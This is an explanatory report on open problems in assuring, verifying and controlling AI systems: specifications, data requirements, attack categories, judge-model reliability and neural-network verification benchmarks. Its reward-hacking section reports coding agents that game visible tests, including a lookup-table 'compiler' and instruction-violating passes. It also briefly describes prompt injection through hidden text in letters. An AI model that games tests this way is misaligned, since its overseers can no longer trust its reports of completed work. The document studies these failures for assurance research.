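# Unsolved problems in the assurance, verification, validation and control of AI systems

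## What it means to assure an AI system

AI assurance uses evidence and argument to establish justified confidence that an AI system is safe and secure enough for a stated use. Most of its vocabulary and many of its methods come from the engineering of aircraft, railways, reactors and medical devices, which must be shown to be safe and secure enough before they enter service. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, set the same condition for AI in *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019). The plan, which sets out what research those agencies should fund, calls for assurance that an AI system will operate safely, securely and "in a controlled manner" before it is widely used.

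The definition includes "for a stated use" because a network that is good enough to sort holiday photographs may be far too unreliable to operate a brake. We can therefore have confidence in a system only for a particular job in a particular setting.

Two imagined systems serve as examples throughout. The first is an obstacle detector, a camera-based neural network that detects whether something is in a vehicle's path. If it misses a pedestrian, the vehicle may kill someone. If it reports an obstacle that is not there, the vehicle brakes hard in traffic and the car behind may hit it. Either way, the harm happens within a second or two, too soon for anyone to review the output first.

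The second is a benefits-office agent, a program built on a language model (a network trained to generate text) that reads claimants' letters and files and can send messages and update records. Its failures are slower and easier to overlook. It might stop a payment a family is entitled to, approve a fraudulent claim, or send one person's medical history to another, and a wrong entry could stay in the database for months.

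### The terms

The council's 2019 plan defines verification as establishing that a system meets its formal specifications, and validation as establishing that it meets the user's operational needs. A specification states required behaviour precisely enough to check a system against it. Suppose the obstacle detector's specification requires it to report every object more than 50 centimetres tall within 60 metres. If the engineers show that it does, the detector passes verification. But a child who has fallen over in the road is less than 50 centimetres tall, so the detector fails validation because of a fault in the specification. A detector can also fail verification and still meet the user's needs, since one that answers more slowly than its specification allows could still suit a depot where vehicles move at walking pace.

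The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) took its definitions of safety and security from the National Academies' workshop report *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021). It defines safety as guarding against new harm that a system might cause, and security as keeping watch over whether the system is still intact. Under these definitions, a vehicle's detector that misses a cyclist because the sun is low has failed on safety, even though nobody attacked it, while a mechanic who secretly swaps the detector's software has breached its security, whether or not the vehicle ever hits anything.

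The first of these definitions doesn't say how much harm is compatible with a system being safe, and the second omits confidentiality. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) fills the first gap. It treats risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that context. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft, for example, differs between commercial and military service. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) describes technical and policy communities using "safety" and "security" interchangeably, and points out that the International AI Safety Report counts malicious use as a safety matter. Readers therefore need to know which harms a speaker has in mind to understand a claim that a system is "safe".

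Robustness is keeping correct behaviour when inputs or conditions change, whether by accident or through an adversary's actions. An agent lacks robustness if it makes the right decision on a typed letter but the wrong one on a crooked photograph of the same letter. The definition here requires correct behaviour because under the National Academies workshop's weaker wording, outputs that "change in predictable ways as inputs change", a detector that reported a clear road in all weathers would qualify as robust.

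Control means keeping a running system's behaviour within set limits and being able to correct or stop it. If a bad software update causes the benefits-office agent to reject valid claims, an office with control over the agent can halt it and reverse the entries, and a cap limits how many claims the agent can reject without a human signature. These measures work even though verification failed to catch the fault.

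Assurance differs from all of these because it concerns what people are entitled to believe. A detector with no test records might, by luck, never make a serious mistake. It would then be safe but not assured, because nobody would have had good grounds to believe it was safe.

### How engineers assure a conventional system

In an older kind of braking aid, a radar measures the distance to the car ahead and hand-written software decides when to brake. The National Academies committee breaks the assurance of such a system into eight steps. Engineers list the hazards, rate each by likelihood and consequence, choose a mitigation for each, and turn the mitigations into safety requirements. They design and build the system to those requirements, then verify and validate it. They maintain and monitor it in service, and they document the whole process, in some industries for a regulator who certifies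 the result.

One hazard for the braking aid is that the vehicle hits a stationary car because the brakes came on too late. The engineers might derive the requirement that the software must command full braking within a tenth of a second when the measured distance falls below the stopping distance for the current speed. A designer assigns this requirement to one module, and a programmer implements it as a comparison between two numbers. A reviewer can check that line of code, and a tester can feed in distances just above and just below the threshold and time the response.

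Requirements tracing is the record that ties these together. It can be followed forwards to check that every requirement has some code and a test, or backwards to check that every piece of code serves a requirement. The backward trace exposes any function with no recorded purpose. Together, the two traces support the goal in the council's 2019 plan, a system that "does exactly what it is supposed to do and no more".

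Engineers often draw the sequence as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side, construction at the bottom, and testing going up the right. The sequence is meant to catch errors early, because a mistake in the requirements costs far more to fix once the system is built. In many industries, the developer then presents the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards make the system acceptable for its intended use.

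This approach has a very good record. The National Academies committee cites a 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person flying every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. But the method depends on the system continuing to operate in surroundings like those its designers considered.

### Which link breaks when behaviour comes from data

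The obstacle detector is a learned component whose behaviour comes from training on data, and no programmer writes rules describing what a pedestrian looks like. In outline, people collect many road images, draw a box around each object, and label the box "pedestrian", "cyclist" and so on. The detector's network starts with poor settings for its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output for an image. An algorithm runs the images through the network and computes a score, the loss, that measures how far the outputs are from the human labels. It then adjusts the parameters slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times.

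Developers make the language model inside the benefits-office agent with the same kind of procedure on a larger scale. They first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then train it further on particular tasks.

The detector's code mostly multiplies and adds, and much the same code with different parameters would distinguish cats from dogs. An engineer therefore cannot point to the part of the software that fulfils the requirement "report any pedestrian within 40 metres", which breaks the trace from requirement to code. The trace from code back to requirement also breaks, because no single parameter has a stated purpose that a reviewer could check.

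According to the National Academies committee, training examples take the place of the written specification, but they are a poor substitute for two reasons. First, they are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible image, so safety depends on the assumption that the network will respond sensibly to inputs that lie between its training examples. Second, they do not determine which rule the network learns. The committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. The labels were consistent with both this rule and the one the developers wanted.

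Much of the conventional process still applies. Engineers can list hazards, write requirements for the vehicle as a whole, and run tests. They can also partly restore traceability by linking each requirement to data. The National Academies committee proposes that designers divide the detector's operational domain (the range of conditions it is meant to work in) into scenarios. For each scenario, they specify how much training data the network needs and what variation the data must contain, and a separate team gathers its own data for testing. This is a real improvement on using whatever images are available, but linking a requirement to a data set shows only what the developers tried to teach the network, not whether it learned it. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, at the University of York, rank systematically specifying traceable safety requirements for machine learning among the field's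 most significant assurance challenges.

When conventional software fails, investigators can usually trace the failure to a line that a programmer can change without altering the rest of the program. This is true even of a modern car's software, which nobody reads in full. The usual remedy for a learned component is more training, which can alter parameters throughout the network, so earlier test results may no longer hold. Standards bodies have been wary for related reasons. The National Academies committee notes that many current safety standards do not directly consider machine learning, and that some forbid certain uses of it.

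The break is harder to see with the benefits-office agent, because the office can write its requirements into the system in plain English, and an instruction such as "never disclose one claimant's file to another" looks like a rule in a program. The model processes the instruction as text, just as it processes the claimants' letters, and the instruction influences the output only as far as training has made it do so.

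### Doing, learning and revealing the wrong thing

So far this section has assumed that nobody is trying to make the system fail. The council's 2019 plan sorted deliberate attacks by whether they make an AI system "do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing". It paired the first result with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. It paired the second with data poisoning, which is tampering with training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It paired the third with model inversion, which is reconstructing private training data, or features of it, from a model's outputs or parameters. The plan added that technical solutions "remain elusive".

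The Software Engineering Institute (2023), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, bases its introductory lesson on this division. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from Sandia National Laboratories, Kegelmeyer (2023) uses nearly the same categories, named "subvert", "evade" and "reveal", and adds a fourth, "apply", for using machine learning as a weapon.

Security engineers traditionally sort attacks by the property that the system loses: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and behaviour stay as they should be) or availability (the service answers when someone needs it). NIST (2025), the US standards agency, follows that tradition in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with "privacy" in the place of confidentiality. The two schemes line up roughly like this:

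| The system is made to | Attack named in the 2019 plan | Property lost | Obstacle detector | Benefits-office agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the wrong thing | Adversarial example | Integrity | Stickers on a barrier cause the network to miss it | Text hidden in a letter leads the agent to approve a claim |
| Learn the wrong thing | Data poisoning | Integrity or availability | Doctored images train the network to ignore anything bearing a certain mark | Forged past decisions train the model to favour one group of claims |
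| Reveal the wrong thing | Model inversion | Confidentiality | An outsider reconstructs faces from the training footage | An outsider draws claimants' details out of the model |

The rows don't always match NIST's headings. Availability has no row of its own, although NIST lists attacks that slow a model down, and for a moving vehicle a late answer can be as bad as a wrong one. Poisoning appears under more than one of NIST's headings because "learn" refers to the stage where the attacker gets in, while the damage comes later and can take several forms.

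The plan's pairing is also out of date. Hidden text in a letter is a case of prompt injection, in which a language model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction. The 2019 sentence omits prompt injection, and NIST lists it under integrity, availability and privacy, since one letter could make the agent alter a record, stop working or send out a file. Model inversion concerns training data, but the agent also has access to live case files. The three verbs are still worth keeping, with a wider set of attacks under each, because a defender can use them to decide whether to work on the inputs, the training process or what the system gives out. The older triad is still useful for checking what the verbs miss.

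Accidents can cause much the same failures as attacks. Fog can hide a barrier from the network, just as stickers can. The bear classifier learned the wrong thing without any sabotage. So did the skin-lesion models that Katherine Heller of Duke University and Google described at the National Academies workshop, which relied on surgical scars because their training images came from patients who had already had operations. The agent could paste one claimant's details into a letter to another without anyone asking it to.

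Whether a failure is accidental or caused by an attacker matters a great deal for assurance, though it may matter little to the person harmed. An accidental failure that occurs on one in ten million images may be tolerable, because the vehicle will seldom meet such an image, but an attacker who finds that image can present it every day. How often a system fails in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform under attack, and an assurance effort needs evidence about both.

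Assuring an AI system begins with writing down what it must do, since proofs and tests both need something to check against. Engineers then prove what they can and test the rest. The council's 2023 plan calls it a fundamental question how much testing is enough for a system whose behaviour nobody can fully explain. Engineers next defend the system against attacks that make it do, learn or reveal the wrong thing, and then set limits that hold while it is running, to deal with failures the earlier steps missed. Finally, someone has to judge whether the evidence justifies putting the system to use. Each step has open research problems, which provide a basis for judging what US federal agencies have funded and what they should fund next.

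## Writing down what the system must do

Engineers start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to what each part of the system must do. For the vehicle that carries the obstacle detector, the worst hazard is hitting a pedestrian because it brakes too late. Suppose the vehicle travels at up to 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, and can decelerate at 6 metres per second squared. Stopping takes about 23 metres (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). If the detector and the brakes together need one second to respond, the vehicle covers another 17 metres first. The detector must therefore report any pedestrian in the vehicle's path by the time they are 40 metres away.

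The other main hazard is braking hard when nothing is in the way, so the system also needs a limit on false alarms. The two requirements conflict, because lowering the detector's reporting threshold makes it miss fewer people but raise more false alarms. Engineers need the severity ratings from the hazard analysis to choose the threshold.

The 40-metre stopping distance also depends on the road. On ice, where the same vehicle might slow by only 1.5 metres per second every second, it would need about 110 metres. So the engineers write down an operational domain, for example daylight, no ice or snow, and streets with a limit of 60 km/h or less. A narrow domain makes every later step easier. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency-braking system. This shows that engineers can carry out the whole method, but the system ran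 in a simulator and its domain was deliberately minimal.

The vehicle also has to detect when it has left its domain. The National Academies committee points out that if the vehicle uses a camera and a learned component to recognise fog, that check will make errors too.

Each of the committee's scenarios describes a situation within the domain, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and specifies the weather and the parked cars. The catalogue of scenarios should be exhaustive, which is realistic for a warehouse robot but much less so for a car on public streets.

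The work resembles the engineering of any braking system until someone has to define "pedestrian" for the detector. A camera image might contain two million pixels, each with three numbers for its colour. A specification in those terms would be a condition on six million numbers that holds exactly when a pedestrian is in view. Nobody knows how to write such a condition, because a man in a dark coat at dusk and a child half hidden by a van share no pattern of pixels that a formula could capture. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that semantic properties, which concern what an input represents, typically have no analytical form. Anyone who had the formula could program it directly instead of training a network.

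Developers use labelled images to teach a network what a pedestrian is, so the definition of "pedestrian" is in the instructions for the people who draw the boxes. Those instructions have to cover cases such as a person on a scooter or a reflection in a shop window. If an annotator overlooks someone, that person counts as background in the training data, and the network learns from the mistake as it does from any other example.

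### What a data requirement has to contain

For each scenario, the National Academies committee proposes requirements for the amount and variation of data. To set the amount, designers collect a trial set, train on growing portions of it, and plot accuracy against the number of examples. This learning curve often follows a regular law, so they can extend it to estimate how much data a given accuracy would require. Suppose the detector misses 8% of cyclists at dusk after training on 10,000 images and 4% after 100,000. If every tenfold increase in images halves the misses, reaching a 1% miss rate takes 10 million images, and reaching 0.1% takes about 20 billion.

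More data alone will therefore rarely be enough. The National Academies committee compares the 97.0% accuracy of the best vision algorithm on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, with the one-in-a-billion error rate that safety-critical systems commonly require. It concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap by themselves. Setting the detector's accuracy target is thus a design decision that involves weighing the cost of collecting images against the cost of adding radar or other safeguards to catch what the camera misses.

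The variation needed in training data is harder to specify than the amount. For pedestrians, a specification might list height, clothing, posture, lighting, distance and how much of the body is hidden. Ten such dimensions with five settings each give nearly ten million combinations, so designers have to choose which ones to collect. They may also leave out a dimension that matters. The committee found that the validity of a learned component depends on the assumption that its training data cover every important dimension of variation, and that nobody can check this assumption before the system is in use.

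Rare cases need their own requirements because training normally minimises the average error. If one image in 10,000 shows a person in a wheelchair at night, a network that misses every one of them loses only a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. The committee proposes setting a separate error target for each scenario, stricter where the harm is worse, and giving errors in those scenarios more weight in training. This works for the rare cases that someone has thought of. For the rest, designers want a detector of novel inputs, but specifying its data is paradoxical because once they have collected an example of something novel, they will usually train on it, so it is no longer novel.

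Tools for this work are scarce, and the committee puts the shortage first among its research gaps. It says the tools are lacking because machine-learning research mostly assumes the data already exist, whereas a safety engineer has to decide what to collect. Principal component analysis, a classical technique that finds the directions in which a data set varies most, is a start, but on street images it may pick out overall brightness and miss whether people are carrying umbrellas. The committee calls for tools that describe variation at every level from raw signal to meaning, generate scenarios, plan data collection and support accurate labelling.

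Some partial checks are available now. Several teams can write the data requirements independently and compare the results, although teams with similar experience may overlook the same things. Testers can also look for specific faults in the data. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* counts an input as a defect if it falls inside the operational domain but outside the training data's distribution, much as a division by zero is a defect in a program.

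### Three ways to specify the benefits-office agent

The National Academies committee left chatbots and other purely digital systems out of its study, and its method only partly applies to them. The office can list hazards, such as stopping a valid payment or revealing a medical history. It can also describe the domain, such as which benefits and languages the system covers and whether it handles typed or handwritten letters. But it ends up describing the required behaviour in sentences like "be helpful" and "do not disclose claimants' information". Whether the second applies depends on the context, such as when a claimant's daughter writes on her mother's behalf or a court orders the office to hand over a file. *Science of Safe AI* lists developing languages that can express such context-dependent requirements as an open research problem.

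One option is to train the model on written principles, as Anthropic does for its Claude models with a long document it calls a constitution. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain "helpful" as paying attention to what a person asks for, the goal behind the request, and the standards the person would expect without stating them. When a document contains instructions, which the benefits office will see every day, they want the model to treat them as information and not as commands. They keep a few absolute rules but generally prefer judgment, even though this loses some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". They expect the constitution to be unclear or even contradictory in places.

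Evaluators usually have another language model judge whether a model complies with such principles. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 5 scores particularly high on adherence to the constitution. Such scores depend heavily on the judge. In *BMMS* (2026), three judge models assessed the same 40 responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o against hard constraints in OpenAI's specification. One judge found violations in 14 responses, another in 9 and the third in 17. However, the judges ranked the tested models in almost the same order, so their scores are better evidence of which models follow their principles more closely than of how often each model breaks them.

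Part of the disagreement comes from the principles themselves. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes cases where a judge could not decide whether adding a disclaimer made an answer to a sensitive request compliant. In other cases the judge passed every answer, although the answers differed greatly in usefulness. *SpecEval* (2025) found that the exact wording of a principle could lead judges to fail answers that followed its spirit. Verdicts also can't be checked against an answer key, because OpenAI's published specification has no "ground truth", as *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) points out. That paper instead tests whether a judge that finds one rule broken also finds the whole set broken. The test catches inconsistent judges, but a judge could pass it and still misread every rule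 in the same way.

Another option is a reward signal, a number that training pushes the model to increase. The office might reward the agent for each case it closes without a complaint. Engineers can count these cases exactly, but the count doesn't show whether the reward matches what the office wants. An agent could raise the count by approving every claim.

Hard limits on the agent's tools avoid much of this difficulty. Ordinary software outside the model could block letters to any address not on the claimant's record, or hold every rejection for an officer's signature. Engineers can trace each limit to a few lines of code and test it in the conventional way, though enforcing limits on a running agent raises other problems. These limits also cover only some errors. A limit on addresses can stop a letter from going to a stranger, but it cannot stop the letter from including a paragraph from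 someone else's file.

The office should write a hard limit for every harm it can describe in terms of tools and records, and rely on principles only for the rest, which will always include "be helpful".

### Passing the test without doing the task

Goal misspecification occurs when developers train or select a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system does well on the stand-in but worse on the real aim. Researchers call the resulting behaviour reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a harmless case. OpenAI built a reward meant to give its models a "nerdy" personality, but the reward happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Several versions of ChatGPT then mentioned goblins constantly.

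Programming provides the best measurements, because developers often judge an agent's code by automated tests alone. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests that exercised one feature at a time. A second, hidden set of tests combined the same features without adding requirements. The measure is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. This difference should be zero for a program that meets the specification.

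One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version had the higher visible score, so it discarded the real compiler.

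Such blatant exploits were rare. More often, the agents built features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, which seems too broad, since some of it may just reflect how hard the tasks are. The mixed results of their attempted remedy also suggest this. When they added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. Whatever the cause, a customer who sees only the visible score would not see the gap.

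Other experiments rule out lack of skill as the explanation. The tests in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) contradict the written task, so a model can pass only by violating its instructions. GPT-5 did so 54% of the time on one set of these tasks. Rates vary widely with the model and the task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), they ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But Rogero cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as finding that the later Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of its runs on tasks from an early version of another benchmark.

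Telling a model not to cheat doesn't reliably stop it. In METR tests from 2025 that Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% both with the original prompt and after the testers added "Please do not cheat". It rose to 95% when they asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended. Training on principles may not be enough either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that such training did not prevent reward hacking in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, although larger models might respond differently.

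Reward hacking also distorts the evidence assessors rely on. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success, and METR considered neither figure robust.

An AI system can produce a correct result without following the task it was given. *Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science* (Twist, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reproduced a published accuracy of about 0.89 using a different procedure and a different subset of the data. Anyone who compared only the final numbers would have accepted the result. The benefits office therefore has to specify both which decisions are right and how the agent should reach them, including which documents it must consult.

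### Translating plain language into formal requirements

Language models might translate requirements written in English into a formal language that software can check. The National Academies committee considers them effective at this, and recent measurements are encouraging. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested translation into a notation for statements about the order of events, and 11 of 15 translations were perfect or nearly so. It recommends that a person check complex "if this, then that" requirements. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a system that generates several candidate translations and selects one. The system succeeded 89.7% of the time with one language model and 75.7% with another. It did worse when the original statement was misleading or wrong, because the models tended to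 produce something that looked valid.

That tendency matters because a faulty translation can look sensible. Take the rule "the agent must not send a claimant's file until an officer approves". A natural translation is "(not send) until approve". In standard temporal logic, "until" requires the approval to happen eventually, so the formula is violated if the officer never approves and the agent never sends the file, even though the office would be happy with that outcome. The formula also restricts nothing after the first approval, so one approval would let the agent send the file to any number of people.

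Software can check whether this formula is well formed and whether the agent satisfies it, but not whether it expresses what the office meant. The researchers could score their translations against reference answers. The office has none, so validation means asking its officials whether the formula captures what they wanted. Better language models will make fewer mistakes, but someone still has to find the ones that remain. Officials who don't read logic can help if an engineer shows them concrete sequences of events that the formula allows or forbids, such as the one with a single signature and ten letters, which they would probably object to at once.

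A translation can lose meaning even when it stays in English. *BMMS* lost some exemptions when it turned written principles into checkable obligations. One obligation kept its prohibition but lost the exception for cases where obeying it would enable a more severe harm. A judge working from the shortened version would penalize a model for doing what the original allowed.

Translation also leaves the basic terms undefined. A language model can easily produce "always, if a pedestrian is within 40 metres, report an obstacle", but "pedestrian" is only a symbol, and its meaning still has to come from the labelled images. "Disclose" in the agent's rules has the same problem. Formal requirements are most useful when every term refers to something software can read directly, such as a speed, an address field or the presence of a signature.

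## Proving that a neural network meets a requirement

A test shows what a network does with the inputs someone tried. A proof covers every input in a set, including the ones nobody thought of. To get a proof, engineers treat the trained network as a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. They choose a set X of inputs and a property ψ (psi) that the output must have, and ask whether this statement is true:

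*for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.*

A verifier is software that tries to determine whether a network's output satisfies a property ψ for every input x in a set X. Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, an x in X whose output violates ψ (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). Showing that no counterexample exists proves the property. If the verifier finds one, engineers can run it through the network and observe the failure.

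For the obstacle detector, X should ideally contain every image that shows a pedestrian, but nobody can write that condition in terms of pixels. Researchers mostly settle for a property called local robustness. They take one photograph that the network labels correctly and let X contain every image whose pixel values each differ from the photograph's by at most a small amount ε (epsilon). The network is locally robust at that photograph if it gives every image in X the same label. With ε = 1/255, each pixel value can change by at most one brightness step out of 255. A proof then covers an enormous number of images, but they all look the same to a person, and each new photograph needs its own proof.

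Engineers can state more useful properties for networks with a few meaningful inputs. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs are physical quantities such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. One requirement concerns the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Engineers can write "distant" and "much slower" as ranges of numbers, so a proof covers a real part of the operational domain.

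### Why the question is hard

Each neuron in a typical network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged (the neuron is "on") and replaces a negative one with zero (the neuron is "off"). If the state of every neuron were fixed, the network would reduce to a linear function, and standard methods could quickly check whether it meets the requirement. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of states. Most of these never occur, but no known method can, for every network, quickly find the ones that matter.

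In the 2017 paper that introduced the Reluplex verifier, Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a question about a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For each clause, a neuron computes ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's terms), where "not C" counts as 1 − C. With true as 1 and false as 0, the result is zero exactly when at least one term is true. To rule out values between 0 and 1, two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is positive unless x is exactly 0 or 1. All these quantities can be zero at once exactly when the clauses can all be satisfied.

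A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could also solve 3-SAT and thousands of equivalent problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. But this result concerns the worst case, and useful networks may be easier to verify than ones built to encode logic puzzles.

### Bounds first, then splitting

Verifiers start by calculating a range that is certain to contain the output. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x), the network's output is their difference plus 0.1, and x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The requirement that the output is positive always holds, because the neurons cancel and leave 0.1.

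The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. It treats the values within a layer as independent, so if two neurons each have a value between 0.4 and 0.6, it allows for one being 0.4 while the other is 0.6. The bounds on their difference are then −0.2 and 0.2, and if the output is that difference plus 0.1, its bounds are −0.1 and 0.3. Because the lower bound is negative, the method cannot prove that the output is never negative.

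Halving the interval for x narrows the computed output range. On [0.4, 0.5], the neurons can differ by at most 0.1, so the output lies in [0, 0.2]. The other half gives the same range, which includes 0 and so just fails to show that the output is positive. Halving again gives four pieces, each 0.05 wide, and on each piece the output lies in [0.05, 0.15]. The pieces cover all of [0.4, 0.6], so this proves that the output is positive on the whole interval. Researchers call this procedure branch and bound.

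A verifier with tighter bounds needs to split less. CROWN, a widely used method, bounds each neuron with linear expressions in the original input, so it accounts for both neurons depending on the same x. In the example, it finds x − x + 0.1 = 0.1 without splitting. It loses precision when a neuron could be either on or off. If x ranges from −1 to 1, CROWN has to enclose the bent ReLU curve between two straight lines, and the best output range it can give is [−0.4, 0.6], compared with [−0.9, 1.1] from intervals. The verifier can then split on whether a neuron is on or off instead of splitting the input range. When x is at least 0 both neurons equal x, and when x is below 0 both equal 0, so the output is 0.1 in each case.

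The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these ideas. It adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds, then splits on neurons when necessary, handling thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. Bounds alone may not settle whether the requirement holds, but branch and bound always would, given unlimited time.

Verification runs out of time because there are too many cases. Halving one input twice gave four pieces. Halving each of n inputs twice gives 4ⁿ pieces, which is 1,024 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, which makes about 10¹⁸⁵⁰ pieces, and the obstacle detector's camera supplies six million inputs. If we split on neurons instead, the number of cases no longer depends on the number of inputs, but each undecided neuron can double it, so 50 of them can produce a million billion cases.

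Verifiers usually do much better than that. When ε is small, most neurons stay on or stay off across all of X, and a verifier can use a good bound to settle many cases at once. Both advantages shrink as ε grows, which is a large part of why published proofs cover only slight changes to an image.

Adding hardware helps a verifier only in proportion to the amount added. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the weights of one very wide layer can take up 4 gigabytes before the verifier has calculated anything. Dividing both the weights and the bound calculations between two processors nearly halved peak memory, but it also made the verifier fall back on interval bounds in parts of the network. On one six-layer network, the bounds were off by more than 700. Dividing only the weights left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

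### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The best evidence on the state of the art comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every team's verifier on the same problems at equal hardware cost. Each problem combines a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN came first. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six groups of problems.

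| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Advice is right over a range of flight conditions | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence filter for chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | Rewordings get the same label | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Generator of obstacle images, with a distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Estimated distance matches the requested one | 21 | 8 | 12 |
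| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | Label survives small pixel changes | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Label survives changes of 1/255 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel up to 150,528 values | Label survives small pixel changes | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Participants voted on which problems to include, and almost a third of the problems came from the sentence filters, so the 94% does not estimate what share of real networks engineers could verify. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 problems chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty. Those problems came from image classifiers trained specifically to be provable.

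There has still been clear progress. Verifying a single ACAS Xu property originally took from seconds to days. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 within a limit of about two minutes each. The field is also growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted 8 teams and 16 main-track groups of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later there were 13 verifiers and 24 groups. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

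One group of problems resembles the obstacle detector's task. It uses a cut-down version of the object detector YOLO on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be proved is that at least one of the boxes the network draws still identifies the same object after small changes to the image. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. A vehicle's camera image has several hundred times as many pixels as these test images.

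The National Academies committee judged in 2025 that verification was "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models. It named VGG16 as a case that would need more memory-efficient software, and the 2026 results show that verifiers can now handle at least some questions about that network. But VGG16 dates from 2014, and the gap remains. Kimi K2, an open language model released in 2025 by the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG16. The gap is wider for transformers, the type of network behind language models. The vision transformers in the table have fewer than 80,000 parameters and label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

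Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with 123 for the winner, but this result may not be sound. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had removed any for which an attack found a counterexample, so a faulty verifier that always returned "proved" could have got a perfect score. On other groups of problems, the organisers counted ten of ACT's results as incorrect or missing a counterexample.

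As the episode shows, the organisers can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but they usually have no independent way to check an answer of "proved". NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94 answers marked wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, and even the winner had one. Some disagreements come from rounding, because verifiers often treat the network's arithmetic as exact when it actually runs on approximate numbers. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

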